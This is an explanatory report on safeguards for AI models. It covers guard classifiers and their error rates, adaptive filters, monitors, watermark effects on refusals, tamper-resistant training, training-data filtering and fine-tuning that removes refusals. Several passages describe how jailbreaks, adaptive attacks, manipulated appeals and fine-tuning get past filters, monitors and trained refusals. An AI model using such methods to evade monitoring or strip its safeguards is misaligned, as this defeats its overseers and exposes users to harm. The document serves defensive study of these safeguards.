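Llama Guard is an external guard, a separate model from the one it protects. A native guard instead uses signals from inside the protected model, as Google's probes do. *PGuard* (2026) is a native guard that can score an answer while the model is still writing it, and in the paper's tests it did so every ten tokens. An external guard takes more compute to run, but because it reads only text, a company can keep the same guard when it fine-tunes or replaces the main model.

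### The guards available in 2026

Recent open guards include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron guards, YuFeng-XGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Their training sets are far larger than the first Llama Guard's. *TRACE* lists 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard.

No single guard is best for every purpose. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells guards. Some filters were specialised guards, and others were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4, that the researchers asked to judge each text. The best filters of both kinds detected 93 to 96 percent of plainly harmful requests and answers, with similarly low false positive rates. The specialised guards were typically about five times as fast.

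The results were different for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safety training or filters. General-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four test sets and raised fewer false alarms. But they were slower, and the closed ones cost ten to a hundred times as much. Two specialised detectors did best on prompt injections.

The false positive rates may be higher in practice, because the researchers tested only 300 harmless requests and deliberately left out borderline ones, such as a nurse asking how much morphine would be fatal. Even a filter that flagged none of the 300 could have a true false positive rate of about 1 percent, and borderline requests would probably raise the rate.

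A September 2026 comparison gives less flattering results. The makers of one guard ran it and published it in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026). These are the results for Meta's and NVIDIA's guards on the test set it calls "clean":

| Guard | Weights | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | 10% | 9% | 55 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8 billion | 26% | 4% | 243 ms |
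| Llama Guard 3, small | 1 billion | 32% | 9% | 21 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 38% | 7% | 86 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43% | 2% | 63 ms |

Nemotron 3.5 missed the fewest harmful cases but flagged more than twice as many harmless ones as the larger Nemotron did. Part of the difference may be that Nemotron 3.5 blocks more readily. At a hospital where staff make 1,000 harmless requests a day, a guard with a 9 percent false positive rate would block 90 of them.

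### Four ways to adapt a filter

An operator can change a filter's threshold, its written policy, its stored examples or its weights.

| What changes | Example | What the operator has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Qwen3Guard's strict mode | Change one setting | Catches more attacks only by blocking more harmless requests |
| Written policy | gpt-oss-safeguard | Edit a document | Depends on the guard's understanding of the text |
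| Stored examples | One version of Rapid Response | Add examples of a new attack | Works best on similar attacks |
| Weights | AdaptiveGuard | Train the guard again | Can make the guard forget what it knew |

The easiest way to adapt a filter is to change its threshold. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a "Controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and in strict mode the operator treats controversial text as unsafe. But changing the threshold doesn't help when the filter scores a harmless request above a harmful one. If a nurse's harmless question scores 0.75 for harm and a disguised request for a poison scores 0.65, no threshold will block the poison request and allow the nurse's question.

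### Policies the guard reads at run time

A conventional guard learns its policy during training, so a company that wants different rules may have to collect new examples and retrain it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with about 20 and 120 billion weights, instead reads the policy each time it judges a text. The developer writes the policy in ordinary language, and the guard reasons about how it applies, then gives a verdict and an explanation.

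The hospital could write a policy that lets staff ask about fatal doses but bars answers that include another patient's name. If the rule blocked legitimate referrals, someone could reword it that afternoon. The filter's explanation would also help staff tell whether a wrong verdict came from an unclear policy or poor reasoning.

This flexibility takes time and computing power, because the guard generates its reasoning before it decides. OpenAI acknowledged at the release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. A written policy is therefore most useful when the rules change often or there are few examples of a new kind of harm. A fast classifier can also pass uncertain cases to the slower guard, as in Google's tests.

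Inan and colleagues had already shown that users could change the categories in Llama Guard's prompt, but *TRACE* lists all four generations of Llama Guard as lacking support for custom categories. It lists gpt-oss-safeguard, YuFeng-XGuard and NVIDIA's 8-billion-weight guard as supporting them.

*AdaGuard* (2026) uses guards that reason about whether a text complies with a policy, and *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark for guards that receive their policy in the prompt. *UniGuard* (2026) compared its guard, which has only 0.6 billion weights, with PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-8B, two models trained to detect policy violations. It converted every guard's labels to "safe" or "unsafe" to make the scores comparable. With only these two labels, the comparison can show whether a guard blocked the right text, but not whether it applied the right rule.

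### Learning from a handful of attacks

In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues argued in *Rapid Response* that developers should prepare to react quickly to jailbreaks instead of trying to build a filter that nobody can defeat. In their method, a language model writes many variations of one or a few observed examples of a new attack, and the filter learns from the whole collection.

Peng and colleagues tested five ways of using the variations. In one, the operator stores them and, for each new request, adds the most similar ones to the guard's prompt. The guard's weights stay the same, so removing a bad example takes effect at once. The best method fine-tuned a classifier on the variations, which changed its weights.

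With one example of each attack strategy, this method reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15. An attack that had worked 60 percent of the time would then work less than 0.25 percent of the time if it was similar to the examples, and less than 4 percent if it differed from them. The results depended on the number and quality of the variations the language model wrote.

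The operator still has to notice the first example of a new attack, because the filter can't learn from one that produces no complaint or alarm.

### Noticing that an attack is new

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer service chatbot accepts any text from users. They first tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests, and it blocked 72 percent. When they disguised each request in three different ways, the block rate fell to 50 percent for one disguise, 20 percent for another and 12 percent for the third.

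AdaptiveGuard looks for prompts that differ from its ordinary training data, whether that data was safe or unsafe. It is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million weights, less than a fiftieth of the size of the Llama Guard they tested. During training, it learns to separate ordinary prompts from a collection of jailbreaks using a quantity called energy. With the usual settings, this is

energy = −log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

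where a and b are the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe". If the scores are 6 and −2, the classifier strongly favours one answer and the energy is about −6. If they are 0.5 and 0.3, the energy is about −1.1. Training penalises high energy for ordinary prompts and low energy for jailbreaks.

Once the filter is in use, it measures how far each new prompt is from the ordinary ones:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

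Here f is a list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the classifier, and μ is the average of these lists over training prompts, with one average for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. Σ describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If there are only two numbers and they are unrelated, a prompt that is three standard deviations from the average on one and four on the other has a distance of √(3² + 4²), or 5. If a prompt's distances from the safe and unsafe averages both exceed a threshold, the filter treats the prompt as new and updates a small set of weights through an adapter.

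AdaptiveGuard detected 95.5 percent of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8 percent of the prompts it flagged as new were jailbreaks. It then needed a median of two updates, and at most 38, to reach its best defence against each kind of attack. Llama Guard, trained on new attacks in the same experiment, needed a median of four and at most 44.

Yang and colleagues also measured forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On ordinary prompts, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 85 percent after the final updates, compared with 80 percent for the best Llama Guard model. Its score varied by only 0.4 percentage points during the updates, so it forgot very little. It still made many errors. If precision and recall were both 85 percent, the filter would miss 15 percent of harmful prompts, and 15 percent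 of the prompts it blocked would be harmless.

Like the misuse monitors, the filter would raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where new attacks are rare. If the test had equal numbers of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, the filter wrongly flagged about 3.2 percent of the ordinary ones. At that rate, with 10 new attacks among 10,000 ordinary prompts, only about 3 percent of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

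A novelty detector can select prompts for a person to review, but it can't determine which ones are attacks. A harmless prompt may be unusual because it is in Welsh or concerns a road that opened last week. If the operator automatically labelled every flagged prompt as an attack, the filter would train mostly on harmless prompts with the wrong label.

### Learning from users who may be lying

Wong wants a guardrail to learn from users' behaviour and adjust its thresholds accordingly. Suppose a filter blocks any request that scores 0.70 or more, and every accepted appeal raises the threshold by 0.01. A fraudster who wins 16 dishonest appeals raises it to 0.86, and the filter then lets through a phishing request that scores 0.85 for every customer of the service.

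The threshold would drift upward even if every appeal were honest. People complain when a filter blocks a harmless request, but they rarely report a harmful one that it allowed. At five honest appeals a week, the threshold would reach 1.00 in six weeks, and the filter would block almost nothing. Reinforcement learning based on user approval would have the same bias, since a fraudster approves of an answer that helps with fraud.

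False reports can make a filter block too much. If users can flag answers as harmful, an organised group could report ordinary answers on a topic it dislikes until the filter blocks the topic. Wong lists data poisoning among the threats to open-source AI, and it also threatens a filter that trains on its users' messages.

The simplest protection is for staff to approve a blocked request on appeal without changing the filter's threshold. If they want the filter to learn from appeals, a person should check the appeals first. In the example, if reviewers rejected 90 percent of dishonest appeals, the 20 appeals would move the threshold by only 0.02.

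The operator can also limit how fast the filter changes, for example by counting only one appeal per account and capping total movement at 0.02 a month. A fraudster with many accounts could get around the appeal limit but not the monthly limit, which is one reason to look for connections between accounts. Both limits also slow legitimate corrections, so staff need a way to override them in an emergency.

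Before an update takes effect, the operator can test it on a set of labelled prompts that the filter has never learned from. PGuard's developers used such a set to choose its thresholds. If the new version misses many more attacks or blocks many more harmless requests, the operator rejects it.

An operator who compares each updated filter only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline in detection. Suppose a rule allows each update to lower the detection rate by at most one percentage point. Twenty updates that each lower it by half a point would all pass, but together they would lower it by ten points. Comparing every update with a fixed earlier version would reveal the decline. The operator also needs to keep that version in case the filter has to be rolled back, and to add newly confirmed attacks to the test set so that it doesn't become outdated.

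### Attackers who adapt too

*Rapid Response* and the AdaptiveGuard paper tested filters on attacks that did not change in response to the filter. A real attacker can see that the filter blocked a request and try another version. BELLS-O has the same limitation. Its 6,406 jailbreak prompts cover 13 techniques, but Waibl and colleagues left out attacks that a program refines against a particular model.

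Filters do much worse when researchers allow that kind of refinement. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

One reason is that operators want the guard to be cheap, so it usually has far less computing power than the model it protects. An attacker can exploit this with a request that the large model can interpret but the small guard cannot. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI* reports that an attack of this kind worked almost every time on major AI companies' public chat products, even though they resisted standard jailbreaks. Tests on open-weight guards supported this explanation, which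 also fits the BELLS-O finding that large general-purpose models detect jailbreaks better than most small guards. A more capable guard would narrow the gap but slow down answers and raise costs.

Another disadvantage of open guards is that an attacker can download one, test as many versions of a request as needed without alerting anyone, and send only the one that passes. A company that adapts its guard privately makes this testing less reliable, because the downloaded copy no longer matches the one in use.

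*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) takes the use of secrecy further by training the model so that its internal activity aligns with a secret direction when it produces forbidden content. The operator's monitor measures that alignment. In one test, attackers without the monitor refined their prompts against a substitute, and they evaded the real monitor less often than they evaded earlier monitors. Against attacks that did not adapt, the method had the lowest evasion rate for three of four attack families. The training slightly reduced the model's usefulness.

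A hosted service could run such a monitor even when the original model is public, provided it keeps the direction secret. Someone who steals the direction could practise attacks against the real monitor.

### Can a watermark change what a model refuses?

An operator may run a guard and a watermark at the same time, and the two can affect each other. In *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, Hale (2026) reported in September on Lasso Security research suggesting that a watermark could make a model less secure, *The Provenance Tax* by Andrea Siposova. Lasso sells security products for AI agents. "Guardrail" in the headline refers mainly to the model's own trained refusals, not to a separate filter.

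Siposova tested SynthID-Text in its distortion-free mode. Blanco (2026), in *Watermarking IA*, lists seven open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights, though the count in Lasso's own summary is six. Each model did every task once with the watermark and once without, using the same random seed and the same inputs in the same order.

Some tasks required the model to choose a software tool and fill in its settings. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, reports that the researchers ran these tasks at three temperatures, which control how much chance affects each token choice. Six of the seven models scored lower with the watermark. Microsoft's Phi-4 made a different tool call in 16.8 percent of the pairs. Nová, in *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*, notes that overall accuracy did not fall dramatically, because some calls became wrong while others became right.

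The watermark had little effect on refusals of plainly harmful requests but a larger effect under prompt injection. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the share of answer pairs in which one answer complied and the other refused rose from 6.0 to 23.5 percent, and compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points. If the 23.5 and 12.5 figures come from the same run, the watermark turned a refusal into compliance in 18 percent of cases and did the reverse in 5.5 percent.

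Disagreement between a marked answer and an unmarked one is not surprising by itself, because a watermark changes the model's random choices. Two unmarked answers generated with different seeds should differ about as much. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) made this comparison with two open-weight models, using one marked answer and two unmarked ones to each of 500 open-ended questions. The watermark changed the prose no more than a new seed did. But the comparison excluded any question that a model refused to answer, so it did not measure the watermark's effect on refusals.

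Lasso compared the watermark with a change in temperature instead, and found that the watermark caused more disagreement on some models. A new seed would have been a better comparison, since changing the temperature can leave the random numbers unchanged.

The increase in compliance is harder to dismiss because SynthID-Text keeps the probabilities unchanged only on average over all keys, and an operator normally uses one. Many chatbot answers begin in the same context, so a fixed key could favour the same first word each time, perhaps "Sorry" or "Sure". Siposova found that the effect depended on the model and the key. An operator would have to test the key it uses to measure the risk for its own service.

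In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) had found a similar problem with two older watermarks, the red-green scheme and Gumbel-max, though the effect differed greatly between models. Phi-3-Mini became much more likely to refuse harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process. Its refusal rate for these questions was 14.2 percent with the red-green scheme and 43.5 percent with Gumbel-max. When Alibaba's Qwen2-7B used Gumbel-max, its refusals of harmless questions fell by 9.1 percentage points, but its unsafe answers rose by 3.9 points.

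The researchers' remedy is to generate two to four watermarked answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest for qualities such as safety and helpfulness. This largely restored the original behaviour without making the watermark harder to detect. However, the operator has to generate several answers for each request, and the researchers had to modify the Gumbel-max watermark to get answers that differed.

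Anthropic reports that its watermark had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal tests, but refusals and tool calls need separate tests. Lasso recommends testing an agent with the exact watermark settings it will use.

A watermark should interfere less with a separate guard. A guard like Llama Guard can calculate the probability of "unsafe" without sampling any tokens, so a watermark has nothing to influence. A guard that writes out its reasoning does sample tokens, so a watermark could affect it. Its operator should leave the watermark off, since users never see that reasoning.

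### Who a guard protects

The hospital is in a good position to use an adaptive guard. It can write its own policy and keep the feedback on its own computers. Its users are employees whom it knows by name, so dishonest appeals are less likely and easier to investigate.

The hospital could try to catch the altered model's wrong drug doses by giving a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard the patient's record along with the summary, and a policy to flag any dose that differs between the two. None of the tests above measured this ability, so the hospital would need to collect its own examples of correct and incorrect summaries, and keep a pharmacist's check until the guard had proved reliable.

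A company that runs open models for paying customers benefits as well, but it has to expect some of them to probe the filter and manipulate its feedback. The filter can stop careless misuse and slow a determined attacker, which gives the company more time to notice the account.

A fraudster who runs a model on their own computer can leave the guard out, so an update that blocks a new phishing technique on the hosted service doesn't affect them.

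## Safeguards trained into the model itself

A developer can also train a safeguard into the model's weights. Unlike a separate guard model, the safeguard is then part of every copy, and a user has to alter the model to remove it. But the developer cannot update the safeguard in copies people have already downloaded.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) sorts safeguards into four groups. A developer can limit a model's abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, put controls such as filters around it, or restrict who can use it. Only the limits on ability and the trained refusals are part of the weights.

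### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still have the explanation in its weights. In a test of the released version, it can look as safe as a model that never learned the explanation and might try to help but get the answer wrong. However, someone who modifies the first model could remove the refusal and get the explanation.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how often models complied with dangerous requests, and separately tested the models' knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models, which took little computing power. Most of the original models had complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests about biology, and the modified ones complied with up to 95 percent. Their scores on the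 biology questions hardly changed, so the safety training had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

To estimate the danger, the researchers multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, answered about 55 percent of the biology questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85 percent. If both complied with 95 percent of requests, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards in place, most models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. The difference between scores with and without safeguards, which the researchers call the safety gap, therefore grows with model size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

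The formula probably understates the effect of size. Each question has four options, so a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest gets k + (1 − k)/4 right. By this estimate, the small model knew about 40 percent of the answers and the large one about 80 percent. Neither number shows that a model could help someone build a weapon, because the questions are only a proxy for that ability.

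### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning makes the answers in the new training data more likely. If the hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records, every example pairs a request with a helpful summary, and none trains the model to refuse. The weights that produce refusals also affect other behaviour, so training can change them unintentionally. The same forgetting can affect a guard model when its operator retrains it.

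In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) observed a similar loss with circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that as few as ten unrelated examples have undone the effects of some of the best methods for unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

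The hospital should therefore repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, even if it trusts its data and its staff. Dombrowski and colleagues add that someone who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards may publish the model, and others can then misuse it.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a safeguard that would survive fine-tuning. They called their method TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, and set it up as an optimisation problem. Training searches for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

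λ₁ × average of U(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is a copy of the model after simulated tampering. U, averaged over several kinds of attack, is large when that copy makes confident predictions about forbidden text. R is large when the model has lost ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal. Without R, training could replace all the model's weights with noise, which would make it safe but useless.

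The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. In each round, TAR then fine-tunes copies of the model on forbidden material for 64 steps, or weight updates. It measures how much of the forbidden knowledge the copies have recovered and adjusts the original so that the next copies will recover less. The researchers ran 750 rounds. Tracing exactly how each original weight affects a copy through all 64 steps would take a great deal of computation, so TAR treats the copy as the original plus a fixed change. This lets it apply the correction calculated for the copy directly to the original.

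The choice of U mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model for maximizing the simulated attacker's prediction errors, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again. Rewarding uncertainty instead held the attacker back through all 64 steps.

In the original results, TAR lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5 percent to 28.1 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, accuracy averaged 35.2 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for the best of the four rival methods. TAR did less to protect refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

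The protection also reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### Why the early claims did not hold

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, on the models released by the methods' developers. They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. Each attack raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60 percent at least once, close to the unprotected model's accuracy. RepNoise failed in a similar way.

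The published results were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, but they did not show the worst case. An attacker can try repeatedly and keep the most successful copy. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67 percent after five attempts and 89 percent after ten. An average over many attempts is therefore a poor measure of how well a safeguard resists a patient attacker.

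Small differences in the training software and settings also changed the outcome. TAR seemed to work partly by making the first steps of retraining unstable, so the protection failed when retraining ran smoothly. In the first released version, some of the knowledge was accessible without retraining. Accuracy rose from about 25 percent to more than 45 percent when the researchers put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers.

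Wider testing also revealed more damage to the model:

| Test | Unprotected Llama 3 8B | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The last row shows that training one safeguard can weaken another. TAR was meant to remove knowledge of biological weapons, but it also made the model more likely to answer other harmful requests, probably because the model lost some of its refusal training.

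Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard has withstood, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe resisted an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Tamirisa and colleagues' claims for TAR have moved in that direction. Qi and colleagues cite a claim that it resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds.

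### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. Someone who wanted the model to have that knowledge would then have to teach it to the model, instead of uncovering what it had already learned.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for words on a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92 percent of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest can go to a small classifier, which judges whether they contain the unwanted knowledge or merely share its vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

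The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. For the main part of the filtered models' training, they skipped the classifier and left out every document that the word list caught, 8.4 percent of the total. This probably removed a lot of harmless science. For the last part of one model's training, they used the full two-stage filter.

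WMDP is a poor test of knowledge, since a model can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The researchers found that earlier safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either. The filtering didn't noticeably reduce general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension on standard tests. But the models were fairly weak and had no chat training, so the tests could have missed a loss that would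 matter in a stronger model.

Co-author Stephen Casper went further than the results support when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The attack in the experiment took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more.

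O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the harder thing to get. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But once one person has done the work and shared the resulting model, less skilled attackers can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

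### When the missing information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models performed well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. An agent that can search the web could find such material itself.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but all the safeguards failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. This is reassuring when the person needs simple facts, but less so when a capable model can combine several documents and explain them to a beginner.

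The team also trained models on deliberately incorrect biology documents to replace the missing knowledge with false information. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect the false documents taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering training data also suits only some kinds of harm. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Filtering would not stop a fraudster, because a model that can write a polite business letter can also write a fake one from a bank. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering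 can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which use much of the same knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately retrained it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

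The model's refusals gave almost no protection, because retraining cut the refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving the model's general abilities. Removing the refusals and training the model to browse the web accounted for most of its improvement in biology. Even so, the retrained model scored below o3, an older closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two models scored about the same.

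Retraining made little difference to hacking ability. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means the model can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

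The conclusion depends on what the model was unable to do, since its safeguards had failed, so it would not apply to a more capable model with the same refusal training. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons their tests may have missed the worst case. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try teaching the model the material that OpenAI had filtered out.

OpenAI removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving had no clear effect. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. If a fact appears in 20 documents and half of all documents are dropped at random, the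 chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million.

### The best results of 2026

Researchers have begun to measure durability more systematically. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, because earlier papers used different attacks and measures. *TamperTest* tracks a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. Two safeguards may both have failed by step 1,000, but one that lasted until step 900 takes an attacker more fine-tuning to remove than one that failed at step 50.

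*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods resist several hundred steps in independent tests. *Deep Ignorance* reports a much higher figure, 10,000 steps, but O'Brien and colleagues ran those attacks themselves. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, newer attempts to guarantee safety mathematically have not yet been demonstrated on the most capable models.

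*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) explains why tamper resistance is difficult to guarantee. It proves that a model can contain no information about a subject, by the measures it studies, and still learn that subject in a single training step. How fast a model learns also depends on how its weights are arranged.

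A toy model that multiplies its input by two weights, first a and then b, shows the effect. If b is zero, the output is zero whatever a is. A training step changes b by an amount proportional to a, and the model multiplies that change by a again, so the output changes in proportion to a². The first step therefore changes the output 10,000 times as much with a = 100 as with a = 1, although the two models behaved identically before training.

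The proof means that a developer can't assume a safeguard will last just because the model lacks certain knowledge, and has to test how quickly the model regains it. It doesn't show that the *Deep Ignorance* models are fragile, since their developers tested them directly. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is a safeguard that takes a lot of both to undo.

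### Can a trained-in safeguard adapt after release?

A safeguard in the weights can't adapt after release unless someone retrains the model, and on a private computer the user decides whether that happens. TAR responds to simulated attacks during training, but it stops when training ends. R Street's proposed adaptive guardrail has to keep learning while people use it, which requires an operator.

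If researchers find a new way around a safeguard, the developer can train the next version to resist it and publish the new weights. Filtering training data is slower to update, because if a subject turns out to be dangerous after release, leaving it out properly means training a new model from scratch.

TAR went through one such update after its developers discovered that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In the corrected version, changing the question format no longer exposed the model's knowledge, but harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" often produced nonsense. The first version had handled these questions much better, so some legitimate users, such as biology teachers, had good reason to keep it.

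Old copies also stay in use for less deliberate reasons. A company may be reluctant to replace the version it tested with its product, and derivatives of the old version don't receive the fix unless their makers rebuild them from the new one. The hospital could learn of an update through a signed security notice, install the new weights and repeat its own fine-tuning and tests, but the fraudster can keep whichever version has the weakest safeguards.

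## Can these tools justify releasing weights openly?

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before knowing how people will use them, and cannot reverse the decision. R Street recommended its three tools as a way to secure open-source AI, so a developer might cite them as a reason to go ahead. R Street does not spell out that argument, but it needs four premises:

1. The tools work where somebody applies them.
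2. Enough of them stays attached to the model after release.
3. Someone with the power to apply them also has a reason to.
4. The remaining risk is smaller than the cost of restricting release.

If one premise fails, the tools don't justify the release, although the developer may have other good reasons for it.

Most writers on open weights accept some of these premises and doubt others. Casper and colleagues call filters "very valuable" to release alongside a model, but also "trivial" for its users to disable. Concordia AI and Z.AI, in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that efforts to reduce risk have to shift to the period before release and to hosting platforms and other companies downstream. Thinking Machines, an AI company that has released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, favours widening access in steps. Its policy, set out in *A Safe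 Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects to the usual alternative of restricting access, arguing in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that it may move risks to places where nobody can see them.

### Do the tools work where somebody applies them?

For an honest user, the first premise is largely true. A signature check reliably reveals a changed file, and a hosted service can block or notice much misuse. The main objection is that researchers usually test filters and monitors on attacks that don't adapt, and many published defences failed once attackers could adapt to them.

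Supporters can reply that no single tool has to be perfect. Gomes points to aviation, nuclear energy and medical devices, where regulators require several independent safeguards so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose a hosted service has an account check, a filter and a monitor, and each misses 20 percent of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, 0.8 percent of attempts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three.

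Real safeguards tend to fail together, because a request disguised well enough to get past the filter is more likely to get past the monitor too. If the monitor misses half of what the filter lets through, the share rises to 2 percent. That is still much lower than with any one safeguard alone, so the first premise is reasonable for a service whose operator controls all three.

### What stays attached after release?

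All three safeguards are lost when someone runs the model on a private computer. Only the protections the developer built into the weights remain, and Thinking Machines accepts that one of these, trained refusals, is not durable. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more lasting protection but works only for some subjects, and fine-tuning weakens watermarks in the weights.

One reply is that most people won't bother to remove the safeguards. Concordia AI and Z.AI divide potential misusers into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. A safeguard that stops only ordinary users would still stop a lot of people.

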